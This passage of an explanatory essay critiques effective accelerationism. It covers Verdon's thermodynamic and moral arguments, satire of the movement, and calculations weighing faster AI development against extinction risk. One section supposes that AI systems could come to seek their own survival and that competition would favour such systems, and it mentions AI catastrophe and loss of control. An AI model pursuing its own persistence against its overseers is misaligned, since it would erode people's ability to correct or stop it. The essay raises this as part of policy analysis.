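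The physics supports the modest claim that driven matter sometimes organises itself in ways that dissipate energy well, and that life may have begun this way. But no known theorem shows that the most dissipative future is the most likely.

### From cells to companies

The middle step of the argument extends the principle from organisms to companies and states, which Beff calls "meta-organisms". The analogy is reasonable, but competition does not reward dissipation for its own sake. For example, a company that heats its warehouse with the doors open dissipates more energy than an otherwise identical rival that keeps them closed, and it makes less money.

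Verdon's own business depends on this. His company, Extropic, is trying to build chips that need much less energy. In July 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu, in the Manifold podcast episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, that the aim was 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. He said that a civilisation's total intelligence is the watts it uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt, so he wants to raise both. That is a coherent aim, and cheaper computing may well increase total energy use, because people will buy more of it. But the goal is now intelligence, and the energy dissipated to produce it is a drawback.

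The newsletter is inconsistent on the same point. It describes matter as converting free energy into entropy when it discusses physics, but describes civilisation as converting it into "utility" when it states the movement's aim. Physics defines entropy but not utility, so the change of word introduces a judgement about what is worth having.

Beff expects the process to end in the "technocapital singularity". But a simple feedback loop between technology and markets gives exponential growth, which never reaches a singularity. Output that doubles every thirty years is still finite in any future year. A mathematical singularity requires each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The newsletter gives no reason why growth should speed up this way, and in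 practice energy, materials or some other limit would stop it.

By 2026 Verdon had softened the idea. He told Manifold that the singularity is like the edge of a black hole, which looks like a boundary from a distance but feels smooth to anyone falling through it. In his view, the singularity seems sudden only because people measure intelligence against their own.

In the newsletter, Beff argues against regulation by citing Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, by which average fitness rises faster in a population whose members differ more in fitness. If half a population leaves one descendant each and the other half leaves three, average fitness is two. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up three quarters of the population, and the average rises to 2.5. If everybody had left two descendants, the average would have stayed at two. Beff infers that societies should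 encourage variety in technology, companies and laws, and that regulators slow adaptation by suppressing that variety.

Fisher's theorem describes how selection works, but it takes fitness as given. The calculation is the same whether a variant is fit because it is useful or because it is good at exploiting its customers. Selection also uses up the variety it depends on. In the example, the fitter type eventually takes over the whole population and improvement stops. A market can likewise end up with one company, so someone who values variety might want a competition regulator.

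Beff's other argument against central control doesn't depend on biology. He points out in the newsletter that regulators have to work with crude models, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that a hierarchy fails badly if someone corrupt gets to the top. These are old and respectable objections to planning, and they apply more to detailed instructions than to simple rules. Verdon has come to a similar view. He told Manifold that he once wanted no centralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary. In his view, because little information reaches the top, little control should come back down, as when the US central bank sets a single interest rate. He could imagine some regulation of AI on those terms, but he thought no current proposal had the right scope and preferred no regulation for now.

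### The Kardashev scale

E/acc measures progress with the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed three types in 1964, and the American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned them into a continuous scale:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. A Type I civilisation uses 10^16 watts, and a Type II civilisation uses 10^26, which is close to the output of a star like the Sun. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, so K is about 0.73.

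The scale is logarithmic, and each tenth of a point stands for ten times as much power. Humanity is nearly three quarters of the way to Type I on this scale, but it would have to use 500 times as much power as it does now to get there. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, this would take ln(500) / ln(1.023), or about 270 years. Doubling the growth rate to 4.6% would shorten this to about 140 years. At the original rate, reaching Type II would take another thousand years.

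Heat becomes a problem long before then. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10^16 watts is about 20 watts per square metre, roughly five times the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Fusion or fossil fuel would add all of this heat. Solar power would add much less if it used sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Beff's newsletter already contained a similar reason for looking beyond the planet, that most free energy lies elsewhere. Verdon suggests moving computers to a Dyson swarm, a huge cloud of satellites around the Sun that collect its light.

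In the interview, Hsu imagined aliens visiting the solar system and being impressed that its inhabitants captured half the Sun's energy, and Verdon agreed that e/acc wants this sort of thing. But Sagan's formula measures only how much power a civilisation uses, not what it uses it for, so a country could move up the scale by leaving its lights on all night and down by insulating its houses. Verdon's own definition is more sensible because it counts only energy that goes towards sustaining and expanding civilisation, but it requires somebody to decide which uses qualify.

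### From what nature does to what people should do

Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that people ought to help. Philosophers call this the is-ought problem and usually trace it to David Hume, who noticed that writers move from describing how things are to saying how they should be without explaining the step. A reader's comment on Beff's newsletter illustrates the problem with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about the chemistry of decay, that is no reason to leave the cancer untreated.

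The Effective Altruism Forum post *What are some good critiques of e/acc?* says that accelerationists do not answer this objection and instead reply that fighting the universe is pointless because the universe will win. The post is hostile, but Verdon told Manifold something similar. He said that nobody has the power to stop progress and that people can only choose whether to cause unnecessary suffering on the way.

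If acceleration is inevitable, it doesn't need a movement to promote it. Yet Verdon evidently thinks that human choices matter, since he takes credit for having held back over-regulation and warns that a pause would lead to a terrible future. He could consistently say that the direction is fixed while the speed and the route are not. People would then have a choice about speed, and they would need a reason to choose the faster option.

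A related objection is that regulators and altruists are products of nature too, since evolution produced caution and sympathy as well as ambition. A parliament that bans a technology breaks no law of thermodynamics. If the will of the universe is whatever physical processes bring about, then a pause in AI development would also be the will of the universe if it happened. To exclude such a pause, supporters of e/acc would have to distinguish the natural processes they approve of from the others, and physics offers no way to do that.

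Verdon answers by appealing to selection. His slogan, "accelerate or die", means that people, companies and countries that adapt quickly will spread while the rest fade away. This gives the argument some content, since a country that gave up new technology might lose influence to one that did not. But it is a prediction about competition, and it has many exceptions. Bacterial spores can survive for very long periods while almost inactive, and a lump of granite can outlast any organism without capturing free energy. Even where the prediction holds, it gives a reason to accelerate only to people who already want to prevail.

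By 2026, Verdon was relying less on the will of the universe and trying to define goodness in physical terms. He told Manifold that e/acc is a framework for working out "what is good, what is moral from first principles". On this account, living systems try to persist, and to do so they must capture free energy and become intelligent enough to predict their surroundings, so persistence, intelligence and energy capture are good. He borrows part of this argument from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and says he is preparing papers with people from Friston's circle.

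He presents the framework as an improvement on hedonic utilitarianism, which he associates with effective altruism. Hedonic utilitarianism holds that the best action is the one that brings the most pleasure and the least suffering. He argues that pain is only a rough signal that one may be about to die, and pleasure is a rough signal of the opposite. In his view, people who pursue the signal end up with slot machines, drugs and endless short videos, and would do better to pursue persistence directly, since that is what the signal was for.

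The warning about slot machines is a good one, and many philosophers outside e/acc would agree with it. But it also applies to e/acc's own measures. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?* suggests that accelerationists began with ordinary human preferences, noticed that the things they liked tended to accompany rising entropy, and then forgot that entropy was only a stand-in, so they now choose entropy when the two conflict. The commenter expects them to reply that increasing entropy was the true goal all along and human desires are the deviation. Verdon's account of pleasure is close to that reply, with persistence in place of entropy.

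Neither side can use physics alone to settle which of the two is the goal and which is the proxy. Evolution produced pain because it helped animals survive, but that does not make survival the only thing that matters about pain. Physics also does not identify what is supposed to persist. In the work that Beff cites, England wrote that nothing at the level of atoms distinguishes a bacterium from the sugar it eats, and that "self-replication" exists only once an observer has decided what counts as a copy. Someone must likewise judge how much a civilisation can change and still count as surviving, since Verdon admits that one that changes quickly keeps less and less of what it was.

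An accelerationist can avoid this difficulty by dropping the claim that morality follows from physics. The case for speed then depends on its likely benefits and dangers. People want long lives, good health and protection from asteroids, and more energy and intelligence would help provide these. Verdon makes this argument too, often more persuasively than his argument from thermodynamics. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion, who works with thermodynamics professionally, could find no connection between the second law and e/acc's social mission and recommended plain techno-optimism instead.

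### Many AIs or one

Verdon holds that many competing AIs would be safer than one under central control. This follows from the tenets but does not depend on the physics, and many people outside e/acc find it plausible. He told Manifold that the greatest danger is a large gap in capability. A company or state with a much better AI than everyone else could predict what others will do, manipulate them and eventually rule them. If several parties have AIs of similar strength, none can dominate and none has much to gain from attacking. He therefore favours open-source models, several rival laboratories and, in time, a personal AI for everyone. He compares this to the right to bear arms.

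He adds that concentrated power attracts people who want it. A safety-minded laboratory might build the most powerful AI with the best intentions and then lose control of it to someone less scrupulous. Spreading the technology would leave no single center of power to seize. Hsu argues further that stopping dangerous AI everywhere would require power over every country, since any country left out could carry on, and that whoever held that power could control the rest of humanity.

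This is a serious argument when the danger is tyranny or misuse by governments or companies, but it is weaker for accidents. If one AI system causes a disaster, the others protect people only if they can contain it. Verdon expects better AI to strengthen defences in computing and biology, and he may be right about some threats. For others, having more developers means more chances of failure. If each of 100 developers had an independent 1% chance per year of causing an uncontainable catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be 63%. With a single developer it would be 1%, although that developer might become a tyrant. Rival systems may also share the same faults, because companies train them in similar ways on similar data.

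Hsu put a version of this to Verdon, suggesting that Verdon's critics would accept as much variety as possible if someone cut off the very worst outcomes. Verdon replied that this is impossible because disruptive inventions also come from the extremes. Nobody can reliably sort good surprises from bad ones in advance, but markets improve through failure only when there are survivors to learn from it, and extinction is the outcome his critics most want to exclude.

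Verdon is also confident because present AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival. They start up, do some work from a set of notes and shut down. People who fear them, he says, are imagining greedy humans. That view is hard to reconcile with his physics, in which every system tries to persist and the ones that do it best take over. He accepts that machines might come to seek their own survival if developers built them differently, and his theory implies that competition between AIs would favour the ones that sought it.

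## What is ineffective accelerationism, and what does it mock?

Ineffective accelerationism is a joke of unknown origin. It has no known founder, manifesto, organised group or press coverage, so calling it a movement would be an overstatement. There are also no known dated posts, profile tags, events or merchandise with that name, and no known uses of the expected abbreviation, "i/acc".

Ineffective accelerationism is missing from lists of accelerationisms, which is some evidence that it is obscure. *Accelerationisms in the Plural* (readthis.wtf, 2023), the preface to a Korean edition of the anthology *#Accelerate*, names varieties concerned with gender, Blackness, biology and cuteness, as well as e/acc, but not ineffective accelerationism.

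Several people probably came up with the phrase "ineffective accelerationism" independently, since it only adds two letters to "effective accelerationism". Finding an early example would not show that later users got the phrase from it.

### How the wordplay works

The "effective" in "effective altruism" is a claim that people can check by comparing what different charities achieve. E/acc's founders kept that word and replaced "altruism" with "accelerationism", which Asparouhova describes in The New Atlantis as a jab at EA. The new name applied effective altruists' favourite word of praise to a policy that many of them feared.

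The word "effective" lost most of its meaning when e/acc borrowed it from effective altruism. A charity evaluator can compare mosquito nets with cash grants, but nobody ranks ways of accelerating civilisation by their results, so in e/acc's name the word is mainly a compliment. White remarks in Citation Needed that no one wants to be ineffective in their altruism, and the same is true of almost any activity. A flattering name is good advertising, but anyone can turn it into an insult by changing "effective" to "ineffective".

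"Ineffective accelerationism" reverses the adjective in "effective accelerationism" but keeps the noun. An ineffective accelerationist would want everything that e/acc wants and fail to bring it about, whereas a decelerationist, or "decel" in e/acc's slang, opposes acceleration. The joke is therefore about competence rather than goals, so supporters of e/acc can tell it as easily as their opponents can.

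The phrase also happens to literally fit an older doctrine, unconditional accelerationism. Its adherents believe that the process is larger than any human project, so in their view no accelerationist has ever been effective. There is no sign that they use the phrase either.

### Self-mockery or a charge of failure

The phrase has no founding text, so its meaning is open to interpretation. It could be self-mockery by people who like technology but build nothing important, or an accusation that e/acc fails by its own standard.

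The self-mocking reading makes sense because e/acc values building so highly. In a post quoted in The New Atlantis, an anonymous supporter listed things worth building: families, startups, spaceships, robots and energy policy. Daniel Bashir, a machine learning engineer, told Santiago Cortés that the most committed supporters tie their identities closely to being "builders" or founders. But many people with the e/acc tag were ordinary users. Someone who posts about space colonisation but works on payroll software might reasonably call themselves an ineffective accelerationist.

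Similar jokes circulated early on. On 16 October 2022, Bryan Cheong noted on Twitter that there was a shortage of Adderall, a stimulant used to treat attention disorders, and that San Francisco had just decriminalised magic mushrooms. He called this "a critical hit against e/acc", in a post preserved by Know Your Meme. The joke was that the future of civilisation depended on programmers getting their medication. On 7 September 2023, a user called tekbog asked, "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks", a fork being a variant of the movement. The post, which Santiago Cortés reproduces, imitates music fans who quiz strangers about the band on their T-shirt. Both Cheong and tekbog made fun of the gap between e/acc's cosmic aims and the people who held them, though neither used the word "ineffective".

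Critics have made the accusation of failure more seriously. In October 2023 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein described what he called reactionary futurism as "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice". In a passage quoted by Fortune, he argued that treating society with contempt would turn people against policies that favour growth. Grimes had given e/acc's founders much the same warning in March. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* extends the charge to electoral politics and compares effective accelerationists to people who have methodically shot off their own toes.

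Klein and 404 Media think that accelerationists have hindered technological progress, which is strictly speaking worse than being ineffective, because an ineffective movement would leave the pace of progress unchanged. A critic could also make the milder charge that e/acc has made no difference.

Verdon, e/acc's best-known founder, has made the milder charge hard to answer by choosing energy as the movement's measure of success. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that energy is objective and difficult to game. But it is much harder to identify a single watt that exists because of e/acc than it is for effective altruists to count the mosquito nets they have paid for. The test may be unfair to a movement that works mostly by persuasion. If e/acc inspired an engineer to build a reactor, that would count in its favour, but nobody would know to record it.

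Both readings are guesses, because the phrase has no documented users. It would probably be self-deprecating if the speaker had "e/acc" in their profile, and an insult if the speaker wanted AI regulated.

### Documented satire of e/acc

The closest documented parallels to the phrase are jokes about the word "effective". *Effective X* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, introduced readers to e/acc and suggested that language specialists might look forward to "Effective Prescriptivism". One commenter replied with a March 2023 Twitter post by a user called cmuratori, who said that ideologies with "effective" in the title usually aren't effective. Cmuratori proposed founding "Effective Effectivism" to create ideologies with that word in the title that were effective at something.

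That is nearly the same joke as "ineffective accelerationism", since both reject a movement's flattering description of itself. But cmuratori may have been thinking mainly of effective altruism, which was far better known at the time, partly because of the Bankman-Fried scandal. Bashir probably had e/acc more in mind when he told Santiago Cortés that people can have opinions without announcing that they are "an effective pragmatist". He was objecting to the habit of turning every opinion into an identity.

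Other contributors to the Language Log discussion mocked the people involved. One suggested "Effective Limitarianism" to give e/acc's supporters something to do besides plotting the end of humanity. Limitarianism is the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth, so the joke is aimed at the movement's rich backers. The post also quotes Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive after Altman's dismissal. Shear said that effective altruism (EA) and e/acc were mostly the same people and differed only on whether wiping out humanity would be a problem. He was mocking e/acc's idea of itself as EA's opposite. He had a point about the shared social circle, but the difference he mentions is significant.

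The blogger Scott Alexander writes comic stories about parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. At the start of *Bride Of Bay Area House Party*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the narrator is deciding which party to attend, and each has the faults of the movement throwing it. Parties thrown by campaigners for more housing are too crowded. The narrator avoids e/acc parties because of rumours of consent violations, saying "they don't know when to stop". The joke extends e/acc's refusal to accept limits on technology to personal behaviour. The narrator chooses a party for progress studies, a milder movement that also favours technology and growth. Its last party was dull, but its parties are said to be getting better.

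Diehl mocks the same refusal to stop in *Silicon Valley's (totally not a cult) Ideologies*, a satirical guide to technology culture. He describes effective accelerationists as nerds who expect AI to solve everything, call sceptics "doomers" and fantasise about becoming space gods. They have concluded, he writes, that "the crazy train shouldn't have any brakes". But Diehl treats more than thirty other outlooks with equal contempt, among them effective altruism, AI doomerism and solar-powered communes, and he doesn't explain why e/acc might be worse than its rivals.

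Todepond makes more of an argument in *e/acc towards what?*, which calls the profile tag "a gang sign" that men in technology use to feel young again. Todepond agrees with e/acc that progress should be much faster, but asks what it should be progress towards and what people are willing to give up for it. This is a good question for a movement that claims to start from physics, where acceleration has a direction as well as a size, so a car that brakes or turns is also accelerating.

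Verdon's answer is more energy and more intelligence. The question is harder for the many people who adopted the tag to show general approval of technology, and todepond doubts they were thinking about direction at all. In todepond's account, many young men join because they want a community and lack good role models. The page invites them to get in touch and join a different community.

### Why e/acc is hard to parody

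None of these satirists addresses thermodynamics, the most distinctive part of e/acc. One reason may be that satire usually works by exaggeration, and the founders had already exaggerated, beginning with a launch that was partly a shitpost. For example, Verdon told Fridman that the movement's goal was for "the human techno-capital memetic machine to become self-aware" and to engineer its own growth "hyperstitiously", and Fridman asked him to define each of those words.

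Hyperstition, a term from Land's circle at Warwick, means an idea that helps make itself true because people believe it. Verdon explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people, technology, money and information all affect one another, that the whole system tends to grow, and that e/acc wants to spread optimism so that it grows more. His original sentence already reads almost like satire, but this explanation is fairly tame and contains little to mock.

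Some posts about e/acc could be either praise or ridicule. According to Know Your Meme, a user wrote on 28 July 2022, "Blessed are the e/acc / For they will inherit the earth". A supporter might post this in triumph, and an opponent might post it to suggest that e/acc is a substitute religion. Supporters also make the religious comparison. When Fridman asked whether e/acc was a cult, Verdon said that they talk about thermodynamics being their god and sometimes do "cult-like things", but have no ceremonies or robes.

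Verdon called this style "meta-irony", by which he meant deliberately keeping other people unsure whether you are serious. He may not always have known whether he was serious himself. *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* describes Beff Jezos as a satirical account whose posts slowly became a zeitgeist. Verdon said he first treated Beff as a character who took his own thoughts a little further than he would. People who met him insisted that he really was Beff, and he came to agree, even before Forbes exposed him. Yet he told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that his online intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified", as Santiago Cortés reports. He gave these two descriptions of himself in the same month. They could both be true if he exaggerated to get attention and gradually came to believe what he was posting, but readers still have little basis for judging whether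 he meant any particular tweet.

Accelerationism had turned a joke into a doctrine before. The 2014 anthology *#Accelerate*, which did much to establish the word, took its title from a hashtag that a small group of friends used in humorous conversations online, according to readthis.wtf. People who believe in hyperstition have a reason not to mind such origins, because they think an idea can become real whether or not the first person to voice it meant it.

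E/acc can also absorb its parodies. Verdon told Fridman that the movement had many forks and that some were "just memes", so a mocking label that ends in "/acc" can pass for another variety. Some buyers of an "i/acc" T-shirt would probably be effective accelerationists. The T-shirt would not prove that a new movement existed, because, as a Language Log commenter said of e/acc's own shop, anyone can set up an online store with ChatGPT in a few hours.

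### What irony does for a movement

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that e/acc grew quickly in its early days because it hid "deep truths" in jokes and shitposts. The jokes were deliberate camouflage against people who care about status. Critics look foolish if they argue earnestly with a cartoon frog, but if they ignore it, its claim goes unanswered. Jokes also make it easy for newcomers to take part. Someone can share a picture of an intergalactic Jeff Bezos because it is funny, get used to the idea behind it, and decide later whether to believe it.

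The evidence for this is mostly Verdon's recollection, and the dates do not support it well. E/acc's supporters joked from the first day, but the movement grew quickly only in 2023, once AI had become a subject of public debate. Andreessen joined after a plain conversation about economic growth. Irony may have kept a small group entertained until events made AI an important topic.

Irony also lets people disown what they have said. Someone who posts about machines taking over the galaxy can treat the post as a statement of belief if it is popular, or say it was obviously a joke if it causes outrage. E/acc's loose structure has a similar effect. Verdon told Fridman that he should not control the movement, that anyone who dislikes part of it can start a fork, and that having many variants makes it "very hard to pinpoint and stop". He also had a respectable reason, since a group that encourages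 people to leave and compete with it is less likely to become a cult. But this structure means that supporters can always tell a critic who refutes one version of e/acc that the real one is different.

This hurt the founders when they wanted people to take them at their word. According to The New Atlantis, Beff and bayeslord said repeatedly that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. Many people evidently did not believe them, since bayeslord eventually announced that there should not be "a single tweet" more claiming otherwise. The confusion was understandable after stories like the one about the supporter who wanted the robots to win. Asparouhova, who is broadly sympathetic, writes that effective accelerationists can be juvenile and let their love of memes overshadow their substance.

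By the end of 2023 Verdon wanted formal debates and longer discussions. He told Fridman that social media rewards polarisation, and that e/acc had been "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem" so that the two sides could eventually talk and find the best position. He said e/acc pushed hard for speed and disorder because everyone else was pushing for constraint. Despite the movement's slogan, "accelerate or die", he said the optimum was always somewhere in the middle.

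## Should technology advance as fast as possible, without restraint?

The case for speed can be made without thermodynamics. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Andreessen published in October 2023, is a long series of statements about what technology does for people, most of them beginning "We believe". It defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and puts Beff and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints".

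Andreessen says his manifesto presents a material philosophy, not a political one, and that he is not a utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto is certainly political, since it lists socialism, central planning and sustainability among the things it opposes. It asserts more than it argues and has a reading list instead of endnotes. But it touches on most of the main arguments for rapid technological progress, and other writers have developed several of them in detail.

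### The record of past technology

Andreessen thinks growth can come from only three sources: more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that because rich countries are having too few children and resources are limited, only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. He lists problems that inventions have eased, such as hunger, darkness, cold and epidemics. American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, according to the economist Charles Jones in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

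Andreessen adds that inventors keep little of the value they create. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value and everyone else gets the rest. By that estimate, a company that builds useful AI would benefit the public far more than its shareholders.

However, technology's good record partly reflects the restraints that people put on it. Governments took lead out of petrol and asbestos out of buildings, and vaccines, which are on Andreessen's list, reach the public only after trials. The Nordhaus figure also supports his case less than it seems to, because a company that receives a small part of the benefits of its product may also bear only a small part of the harm. Markets may therefore produce too much danger as well as too little invention.

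An accelerationist can reply that most of those restraints came after people had seen the damage and knew what to restrict. Trying to rule out unknown harms in advance might have stopped electricity. This is a good reply for harms short of extinction, but if an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study the record. Our long survival is therefore weak evidence that the next technology is safe.

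### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The first claim can be roughly quantified.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. Suppose that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost the lives of 0.7% of the people now living, while extinction would cost all of them. The delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.7 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.3%. In general:

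break-even fall in risk = share of people who die each year × share of those deaths that AI would prevent

If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the threshold drops to 0.07 points.

Even a tenth might take some time. Bostrom, the philosopher who defined existential risk, expects systems just short of AGI to reduce mortality slowly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Delaying AGI also would not have to stop narrower AI that helps discover drugs.

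Calling statistical deaths "murder" does not change the calculation. Someone who holds regulators responsible for such deaths must hold developers responsible for them too, and a developer who raises the chance of extinction by 0.7 percentage points causes the same 60 million expected deaths. Most people also think that killing is worse than failing to save, which would make the reckless developer more to blame than the cautious regulator.

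The calculation counts deaths but not the years of life lost. Most people who die in a given year are old. If they would otherwise have lived another ten years on average, while a typical living person has forty years left, the threshold falls from 0.7 points to about a quarter of that. But if AI could also reverse ageing, an 80-year-old would stand to lose as much as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.7. The calculation also leaves out poverty and illness, which a delay would prolong, and people who have not yet been born.

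Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the argument for people now alive. He compares superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, people have about forty years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when

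(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If success would add only twenty years, the limit is 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching, and few people propose never. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The formulas in his appendix imply that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

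Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before launch (1 in 40), m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, P is about 19%. At that rate, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a wait of eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years when it starts at 50%. If safety work halves the risk each year, P is only about 3%, because each month of waiting reduces the risk much more. Very slow progress favours an early launch, since waiting would barely reduce the risk.

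Bostrom's simplification overstates the harm of short delays. He gives everybody the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to an average of forty remaining years of life. The actual annual death rate is 0.7%, because most people die late in life. Using 0.7%, and assuming the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 6% instead of 19%. The death rate among people now alive would rise during a long delay as they aged, but for the first few years 0.7% is more accurate than 2.5%.

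Bostrom's conclusions also depend on his other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and safety work makes no progress, a 50% risk changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching. He also points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A government that gives priority to the worst off would therefore have some reason to hurry.

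The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and treats people as if they cared only about their own well-being. He thinks most people would refuse a chance to live to 1,000 in exchange for a small risk that AI kills everyone, and might doubt the sanity of whoever offered it. His main objection is that Bostrom does not discuss consent. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence before a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

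Bostrom says clearly that he considers only people who already exist and that his results do not by themselves support any policy. The patients who would die during a delay have not consented to it either. But leaving people exposed to old age, which nobody imposed on them, is different from exposing them to a new danger for someone else's benefit. Requiring a majority could also favour speed, since the majority might not vote for caution.

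### Counting the people who do not yet exist

More than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had considered the same choice with future people included. He imagines humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has about ten trillion stars in total. With ten billion people living around each star, the population would be 10²³, so every century's delay in settling it would lose roughly that many lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

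Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though his premise seems to favour speed overwhelmingly and resembles e/acc's hope of spreading intelligence through the galaxy. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes less than a billionth of the opportunity, while extinction wastes all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

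This means that a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The calculation for people now alive required a reduction of up to 0.7 percentage points, about seven million times as much. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a delay because only one of them counts future people equally. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed. His 2026 paper explores that view without withdrawing the view that future people count equally.

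Accelerationists can accept the arithmetic and still deny that it favours delay, because waiting also carries existential risks. Other dangers, such as engineered plagues, continue in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighed these dangers against the risk of launching AI and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A temporary pause might also become permanent, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could go wrong. If humanity never developed advanced AI and so lost most of its prospects, that would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. A one-in-a-thousand chance of this would add 0.1 percentage points of existential risk and cancel out a great many of the tiny gains that seemed to justify waiting.

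This reply is a good argument against a careless pause. But it is no longer a defence of speed for its own sake, because both sides are now trying to minimise existential risk and disagree only about how.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Andreessen promises abundance as well as longer lives, and Jones's models show how different these two benefits are. In the first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. It is worth keeping the AI running as long as

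v < g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, which is greater than v, so the gamble is worth taking at first. As people become richer, they have more to lose and less need for extra money, so v rises. The gamble stops being worth taking once v reaches 10.

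How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should let the AI run for forty years, until they are 55 times as rich, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and they should not start at all.

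In a second model, society faces the danger only once, when it adopts AI. Consumption without AI grows by 2% a year, and people live for 100 years on average, or 200 if the death rate is halved. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| Value of γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, same death rate | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
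|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption hardly changes the answer, because the well-being that consumption can provide has a ceiling. Longer lives change it a great deal, because they do not lose value in the same way and they directly offset the risk of extinction, since both affect a person's chance of being alive. Medicine is therefore the strongest part of Andreessen's case. Making goods as cheap as pencils, as he hopes, would add little for people who are already well off, though it may matter more to the poor, who, as Jones notes, would rationally take larger risks for higher living standards.

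One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When he gives the future more weight, with unlimited consumption and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk falls to about 3% if AI does not lengthen life, but rises to 91% if AI halves the death rate. This is because his model allows only two choices, adopting AI now or never adopting it, so refusing it means shorter lives for every later generation. If people could wait ten years and adopt a safer AI, they would lose only ten years of those benefits.

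Jones acknowledges that his analysis leaves out both waiting and spending on safety. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the analysis to include pauses, and a 2025 correction to its code showed that a pause of some length was best under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, because the second disaster leaves survivors.

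### Learning safety by building

All these calculations assume that delay makes technology safer, which accelerationists often doubt. Engineers learned to make aircraft safe by flying them and studying the crashes, and it is hard to see how they could have learned this from theory alone.

Bostrom makes a more careful version of this argument. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on stronger ones. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research. He expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months and then slower gains for perhaps a year, by which point the easier problems will have been solved. Waiting just after AGI is built would therefore reduce the risk more than waiting equally long beforehand. In some of his scenarios the best plan is "swift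 to harbor, slow to berth", which means speeding up development and then pausing before deployment.

Bostrom also warns that an early pause could backfire. If companies keep improving chips and algorithms while a ban stops them from training new models, AI could leap forward when the ban ends, giving society no chance to get used to the stages in between.

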